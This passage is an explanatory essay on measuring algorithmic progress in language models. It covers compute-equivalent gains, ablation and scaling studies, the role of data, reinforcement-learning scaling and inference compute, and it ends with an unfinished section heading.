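Compute-equivalent gain puts different kinds of improvement on one scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing an old training method, A, with a new one, B. A method includes the architecture, the optimiser, how compute is divided between model size and the amount of training text, and everything else except the total compute. The gain is the function f(C) for which B, trained with compute C/f(C), performs as well as A trained with compute C. If A needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and B needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP is 5.

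Suppose that A's reducible loss falls with compute as a·C^(−p) and B's as b·C^(−q). Setting B's loss at C/f equal to A's loss at C gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

On a chart with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines, and the horizontal distance between them is the logarithm of the gain. If p equals q, the lines are parallel, C drops out of the formula, and B reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. If B's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. With p = 0.06 and q = 0.08, for example, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute. A method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP would then multiply efficiency by 20 at 10²⁰ and by 200 at 10²⁴, even if nobody improved the method.

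### The 22,000-fold estimate

Much of the debate goes back to an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (95% interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The researchers collected published test results from that period on two sets of Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank, and found about 231 models with all the details they needed. They then fitted a version of the scaling law in which every weight and every training token becomes more effective by a constant percentage each year.

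Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They saw no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and warned that some innovations may help only at large scale. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for a little under two thirds of the combined increase on a logarithmic scale. A second calculation, based on each factor's average marginal contribution to the predicted improvement, put compute's share at 60–95%. They estimated a 7.2-fold gain for the transformer alone, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

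The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ and choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with better methods might use less text because it is already ahead of its competitors. The fit would then underestimate how useful text is and attribute too much improvement to the passage of time. But developers with better methods might instead use more text, which would bias the estimates in the opposite direction. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% per year was estimated as 93% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5.

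One comparison does suggest that the rate of progress is overstated. Controlled experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37 for β, the exponent on training data in the scaling law, whereas the historical fit gives about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. A ninth of the annual growth behind the figure of 22,000 would compound to a factor of only 3. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, in a later essay for Epoch AI, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency improves several-fold per year, because several methods of estimating it agree on this, but the error bars on the estimates he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year.

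### Putting old parts back

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests running experiments, in which the researcher assigns the method and the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, which remove or revert one component at a time to measure its effect. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced individual parts with older ones, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

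| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each part of a layer | Normalisation after each part | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine values | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layer | Ungated layer (GeLU) | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

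Multiplying the efficiency gains measured for separate components overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the normalisation, position encoding, feed-forward layer and learning-rate schedule all at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency. The fitted curves for the two complete designs differed by only 1.33-fold, though comparing individual training runs gave a 2.7-fold difference. Older components seem to work better with each other than with newer ones.

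All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the main design that preceded the transformer, at this tiny scale. Published estimates for three changes not tested here would multiply that gain by about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is only about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 of the 22,000 unexplained.

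### From LSTMs to transformers

That earlier design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. At each step, learned gates set how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new token to store, and how much of the memory to use for the next prediction. As with linear attention, whatever the network retains from a long passage has to fit into that memory.

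To find out whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. After subtracting 1.9 as the loss of a perfect predictor, they fitted these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Transformer with parts from around 2017: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
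- Modern transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the refinements between them shift the line but barely change its slope. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, where the older transformer's curve gives a reducible loss of 0.81. The LSTM's curve reaches 0.81 only at about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1,400 times as much. With unrounded exponents, the paper gets 1,309. It attributes part of this gain to the new architecture and the rest to the later correction in how developers split compute between model size and training text.

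| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 advice from Kaplan's group | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The three rounded factors multiply to 3,386, close to the stated total. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, with ln 352 = 5.86 and ln 3,386 = 8.13.

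Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 figure by assuming that Hoffmann's scaling law is true and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. By their formula, the waste is a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and grows with the budget. But it is unclear which rule the developers of many older models followed. The 2.6 figure is roughly the measured 1.33 for refined components multiplied by a published estimate of 2 for mixture of experts.

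The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenisers and many small untested innovations could explain the difference, as could errors in either estimate.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The result for 2023 is an extrapolation about five orders of magnitude in compute beyond the final experiments, which took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI's essay calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and points out that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP also falls short of the 2023 frontier, since GPT-3 had used more than twenty times as much compute in 2020.

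Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which changed the exponents without keeping those losses fixed, gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant, so the division of credit is more stable than the total.

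More careful tuning of the LSTM could also narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they probably miss part of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

The estimate for mixture of experts is another weak point. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. Replacing the paper's factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,000, and the share due to refinements made after the transformer from 12% to about 24%.

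### Progress compared with what?

Any single "rate of algorithmic progress" is hard to interpret because the efficiency gain from an algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% per year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. The comparison with LSTMs would therefore suggest rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed.

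Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this explains most of the trend that Ho and colleagues measured. He thinks core methods have improved by perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, not counting the transformer or the rebalancing of model size and training text. One commenter objected that recent DeepSeek and Kimi models use about fifteen techniques that Gundlach's group had not tested, including a version of the Muon optimiser, which the commenter estimated gives a factor of 2 improvement. Gundlach replied that these techniques came after the period his paper covers.

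Gundlach's later paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives a faster rate for the most recent refinements. It analyses a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a set loss as quickly as possible. With the data and model size fixed, efficiency in the contest improved by about 1.6-fold per year. Some of these savings may not carry over to a large model, because contestants tune one small model for speed, but the result suggests that there are still refinements to find.

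### The case for data

All of Gundlach's scaling experiments used the same collection of web text, so they could not measure how much better text contributes. Ho's historical fit also cannot separate the gains from better training text from the gains from models that learn more per token.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and Epoch AI's essay considers his the best case for this view. His clearest example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says their architecture and training setup are practically identical, and he attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to a larger and better-targeted dataset. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by models, that covers the mathematics, code and knowledge questions on which people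 judge models. They also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge notes that two suppliers of this material, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

He also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, to see which change matters more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published such an experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest is UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picked useful pages from a much larger crawl. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks,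 mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold improvement (1.51-fold per year), and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold improvement (1.24-fold per year). The newest recipe on the newest data improved on the 2019 recipe and data by 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the gains from data and models overlap.

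Patel and Han attach several caveats to their comparison:

- Many model changes made larger runs possible in the first place. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. Changes to normalisation and initialisation, sparse attention, and faster attention software push these limits back. Such a change may save nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be indispensable at 10²⁶.
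- Their benchmarks favour ordinary English prose. A dataset called the Pile, which adds scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, scored worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the questions made little use of that material.
- They tuned the learning rate but few other settings, so the figures for model recipes are less certain than their error bars indicate.
- They did not study text written by models, data from new sources, or reinforcement learning, which has supplied many of the gains of the last two years.

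### Whether better data still helps large models

Small models have little capacity to spare, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps less in large models, and their largest run used only about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how the value of filtering training data changes with scale. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of 330 million weights or more and enough passes through the text. Some larger models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because these documents still showed which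 words occur together.

Filtering is still worthwhile today. The filtered sets in the experiment were small, and models soon exhausted them. For the archive's full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that not filtering could become the best choice starting at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times Grok 4's compute. As compute approaches that level, the advantage of strict filtering should shrink gradually, and the factor of 12 that Patel and Han measured is probably too high for the largest models. Their result also reflects more than filtering, because the newer datasets are much larger.

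Byrnes offers a rough check by a different method. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training program, can produce a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient software and 8 for better data. The total is measured, but the division is a guess by Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models. His factor for better data is 1.6 times his factor for better learning methods, whereas Patel and Han measured a ratio of 3.2 between data and model recipes.

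### Objections to Millidge's argument

The most important objection is that the figure of 22,000 describes loss on fixed collections of text. Byrnes argues that better training data lowers this loss only slightly. A model trained on textbooks and worked solutions may do much better in an exam without becoming much better at predicting Wikipedia. Improvements in data may therefore be large and still explain little of the trend that Ho and colleagues found.

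The argument is stronger for benchmark scores, but even there it is hard to account for everything. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can make a small model look remarkably efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes in its essay that some estimates try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress. Scale-dependence also doesn't easily account for the improvement in capabilities during 2025, when training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily than an old architecture gaining from scale.

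Spending on data is weaker evidence than it first appears. A data supplier may receive a billion dollars a year, but Anthropic alone now spends nearly ten times that on compute in a single quarter. The boundary between data and algorithms is also blurred, because the classifier that selects web pages is an algorithm, and so is the procedure by which one model generates exercises for the next. It still makes sense to count both as data when judging how much progress is possible with current architectures, because neither changes the architecture.

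Millidge's view implies that progress may not stay steady. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, and selecting from a fixed stock can improve the data only so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the quality of good human work. Beyond that level, developers have to create examples better than any human has written. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because checking a hard answer is often easier than producing one.

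### Why the studies support both sides

The two experiments seem to disagree about what drove progress, but they asked different questions.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Starting point | LSTM | GPT-2, a transformer |
| Measure | Loss on one collection of web text | Scores on ten benchmarks |
| Training text | The same throughout | A different dataset for each year |
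| Gain from the transformer | 352 | Outside the period |
| Gain from later model changes | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Gain from data | Not tested | 12.0 |

Where the two studies overlap, they agree fairly well that several years of changes to the transformer were worth a small single-digit multiple of compute. In the first study, most of the progress comes from architecture because the study starts before the transformer and measures loss, which better training text hardly affects. The second starts after the transformer and measures benchmark scores, which depend strongly on the training text, so most of the progress it finds comes from data. Neither study shows what share of all progress came from data, because gains in loss and benchmark scores are in different units even when both are expressed as multiples of compute.

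People who think current components can take AI much further can point to the small gains measured from model changes. Language models improved enormously between 2019 and 2025, but architectural refinement contributed little to their measured efficiency, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Compute was the largest source. It grew by about six orders of magnitude in the period that Ho and colleagues studied, while Gundlach's total comes to three and a half. Laboratories can add compute and data without new inventions, as long as they can obtain them.

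Those who expect a plateau can point to the factor of 352 that came from replacing the architecture, by far the largest in either study. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, because incremental refinements have given so little. They also note that a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress, since the largest past gains grew with scale.

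The history is a weak basis for predictions either way. It contains only one architectural change this large, which is almost no evidence of how often such changes occur or whether another is available. The history does suggest that a successor to the transformer could be hard to recognise. According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8-fold in the smallest comparisons to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundred-fold by 2023. A new design that improves faster with compute might start out no better than a well-tuned transformer, or even worse, and its inventors would need a great deal of compute to discover its advantage.

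## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on the same architecture

Both of those studies leave out reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train o1, the first reasoning model, which came out in 2024 and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The method doesn't require changing the network's layers.

The method works best where a verifier, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics, can check whether an answer is right. Researchers call this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

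### One round of training

For example, the model writes several solutions to a competition problem whose answer is a known number. The solutions differ because the model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the solution a reward of 1 or 0. The training software then calculates how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of the group.

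The standard way to do this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For a group of G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. A rare success counts for more than a common one:

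| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for what follows. If the solutions all fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the problem because there are no better and worse solutions to compare.

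Gradient descent then makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. For each token, the software computes a ratio ρ, the probability under the weights now in training divided by the probability under the weights that wrote the solution. It adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good solution originally had a probability of 10%, the push stops once the probability reaches 12%. This prevents one lucky batch from changing the model too much. The updated model writes new solutions, and the next round begins.

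Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected, so the useful steps stand out only over many attempts. A right-or-wrong mark also carries at most one bit of information, however long the solution is, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

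### What the first reasoning models gained

Despite this, the early gains were large. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the probable base of o1, would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two mathematics benchmarks and a similar comparison of two Claude models gave central estimates around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their bases.

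A factor of ten is more than the 7.2 that Ho's earlier study attributed to the transformer, but far less than the 352 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. The tenfold estimate is shaky because nobody outside the companies knows for certain which base model each reasoning model came from, and because the calculation ignores other improvements made at the same time.

The gain also combines the effects of training and longer reasoning, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the two effects. Training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, or roughly a factor of three each if the total gain is tenfold. Ord attributes more of the gain to longer reasoning. In the example he examines, training gave a modest boost at a fixed reasoning length, but it also let the model use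 reasoning some 30 times longer, which helped much more.

### A curve for reinforcement learning

Pre-training had its scaling law by 2020, but reinforcement learning lacked one until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for it. Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share it solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve in compute C:

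R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 2, about the value for their best recipe, a run that reaches C_mid and then doubles its compute goes from 50% of the possible gain to 80%. Doubling again brings it to 94%.

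The recipe, called ScaleRL, was used in a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is an advance because some methods that look good early reach lower final performance, and fitted curves let a laboratory compare methods without training each one to its limit.

The ceiling A describes one model, one set of problems and one recipe, so its existence doesn't show that progress in general will plateau. Khatri and colleagues raised it several times without using a new kind of network. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised it, although they slowed progress at first. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning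 compute.

### The cost of going further

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that the cheap part of this growth is nearly over. He cites OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, which rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, the compute used to answer questions. Scores rise in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the line for training is half as steep, so training alone would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Combining this with published estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for pre-training, he concludes that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

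These returns were still worthwhile while reinforcement learning used little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to its successor o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, and each one after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. Reinforcement learning may also cost more per unit of compute than pre-training, because models spend much of it writing solutions one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training.

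Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord had few points to estimate a slope from. Better methods also change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's performance rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though at far lower compute than o1's. The objection about thin data seems right, and it applies equally to claims that returns are good.

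Evidence from 2026 shows continued gains but doesn't settle how much compute they require. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it gave a model 20 times more reinforcement learning than its predecessor on the same pre-trained base. Coding ability was still rising even though post-training used more compute than pre-training the base, the point at which Ord expects compute requirements to become a serious constraint. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success rates growing with the logarithm of training steps, and smooth improvement on tasks outside the training set. Both companies are describing their own products, and logarithmic growth is compatible with Ord's complaint that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

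In an independent test, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model of 14 billion weights for 200 steps, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the scores, and then continued training to step 350. The scores stayed closer to the straight line when the training set contained only mathematics, but levelled off towards a ceiling when it also contained some coding problems.

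### How pre-training and reinforcement learning work together

Each of the two kinds of training affects how much the other helps, though Ord treats them as alternatives. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in chess, where a small model can become fairly good and a program can check every move. They pre-trained transformers of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

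Lower pre-training loss predicted better play after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the success rate by a roughly fixed amount, which was larger for models that had seen more games in pre-training. The best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million weights to 28% for one of 680 million.

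A language model of 1 billion weights, pre-trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern, as did Cursor's commercial model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing the pre-training loss improved the model after reinforcement learning. The falling loss of OpenAI's base models therefore matters both for what those models can do directly and for how much reinforcement learning can add.

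### Spending compute at the time of use

A trained model can also use more compute on each question (inference compute), most simply by reasoning for longer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can break up a problem, check a result and start again. Ord finds that increasing inference compute a hundredfold often raises a benchmark score from about 20% to 80%, although scores level off earlier for some combinations of model and benchmark.

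The other way is to make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. A model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt can therefore almost always solve it in 500, provided that someone or something can recognise the right answer among them.

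The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance on the other half, its average is also 1%, but it will solve at most half the problems even with 500 attempts at each.

Without a verifier, a developer can use voting, which takes the most common final answer across the attempts. This works well if the model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers. It fails if the model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and extra attempts then make that wrong result more certain. Voting is nearly useless in the 1% case because the right answer would rarely be the most common.

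A verifier can pick out that rare success, but it must very rarely accept wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts at p = 1%, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. A verifier that passes all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones accepts 199, of which only about half are right. If it instead passes one wrong answer in 10,000, about 99% of what it accepts is right. Proof checkers and good test suites can approach this standard, but a second language model judging the answers often can't.

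Training and repeated attempts are partly interchangeable. If training raises a model's chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success falls from 459 to 44. A company pays for training once but pays for attempts on every question, so a lot of training is worthwhile for a popular model even at poor returns.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Epoch AI calculates that the price fell threefold in those eight months and puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold per year. Some of this comes from training models to reason more briefly. Meta penalized long reasoning in Muse Spark's reward, and on some tests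 the model first learned to think longer, then sharply shortened its reasoning, and then lengthened it again to reach higher scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The attack on HAWK

Developers can use inference compute to answer ordinary questions cheaply, or spend a large sum on a single important problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model attacked HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found a weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

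HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew how to find one in HAWK's case until the model did. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but keys would need to be twice as long to provide the same security as before, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

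Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published papers. The one human involved was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A single copy working alone might well have abandoned the idea.

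The result was easy to trust because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. In Anthropic's second result, the model sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. This result was harder to judge because the attack needs far too much data for anyone to run. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

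The costs of these two successes are not representative of attempts in general. The first runs on AES found nothing, and the model kept responding that improvement was impossible until a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas. Searches on three other widely studied algorithms have so far produced less than tenfold improvements. Still, for $100,000, a model whose weights stayed fixed throughout found a result on HAWK that experts had missed despite years of attention.

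### New abilities or old ones made reliable

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent, pre-training sets the limit on what it can eventually do, but that limit is less firm if reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues for the first view. The trained models did much better than the base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but when both had many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

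For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 15.5%, and with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero, because it favours the method that works on the first problem. The average on a single attempt nearly triples to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts the model now solves only one of the two problems.

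The test has a weakness, since enough attempts will produce right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Some later work that checked the reasoning as well as the final answer reached different conclusions about which model can solve more problems.

ProRL, also from 2025, provided the main counterexample. It trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours, much longer than was usual, and reported solution strategies that the base model had not shown. Cheng and colleagues have since reproduced both results. In their experiments, the pattern Yue's group described was the most common, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt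 and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

They also compared the strategies behind the answers. On 240 questions, with 16 solutions per question from each model, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for its base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is much faster. This does not establish that training invented those strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 solutions. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model picks each of its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a given number of attempts.

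Shen and colleagues could examine the effects of reinforcement learning more closely in chess, where they could estimate the probability a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. Success on a single attempt therefore rose steadily, while success within 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models. Meta reports that both measures rose for Muse Spark, but on problems used to train it.

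Researchers have also tested whether training can teach models to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings. However, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that performed every separate step reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Once these models were given a modest number of worked examples of the combination, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

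The failure follows from the advantage formula. If a complete solution appears once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 will contain one about 0.16% of the time. In nearly all the other groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero too.

Qu concludes that the question has no general answer, because the result depends on what the base model can already do. That seems right, and the mathematics supports it. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model could eventually write any solution. A "new" ability can therefore only mean one that now appears within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, training that raises the success rate from one in 100,000 attempts to one in two has given users something they did not have before. It can also prepare for further progress, because the model can combine skills that have become reliable. The strict limit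 is that something has to produce the first success, whether pre-training, worked examples or easier versions of the task.

### Tasks without a verifier

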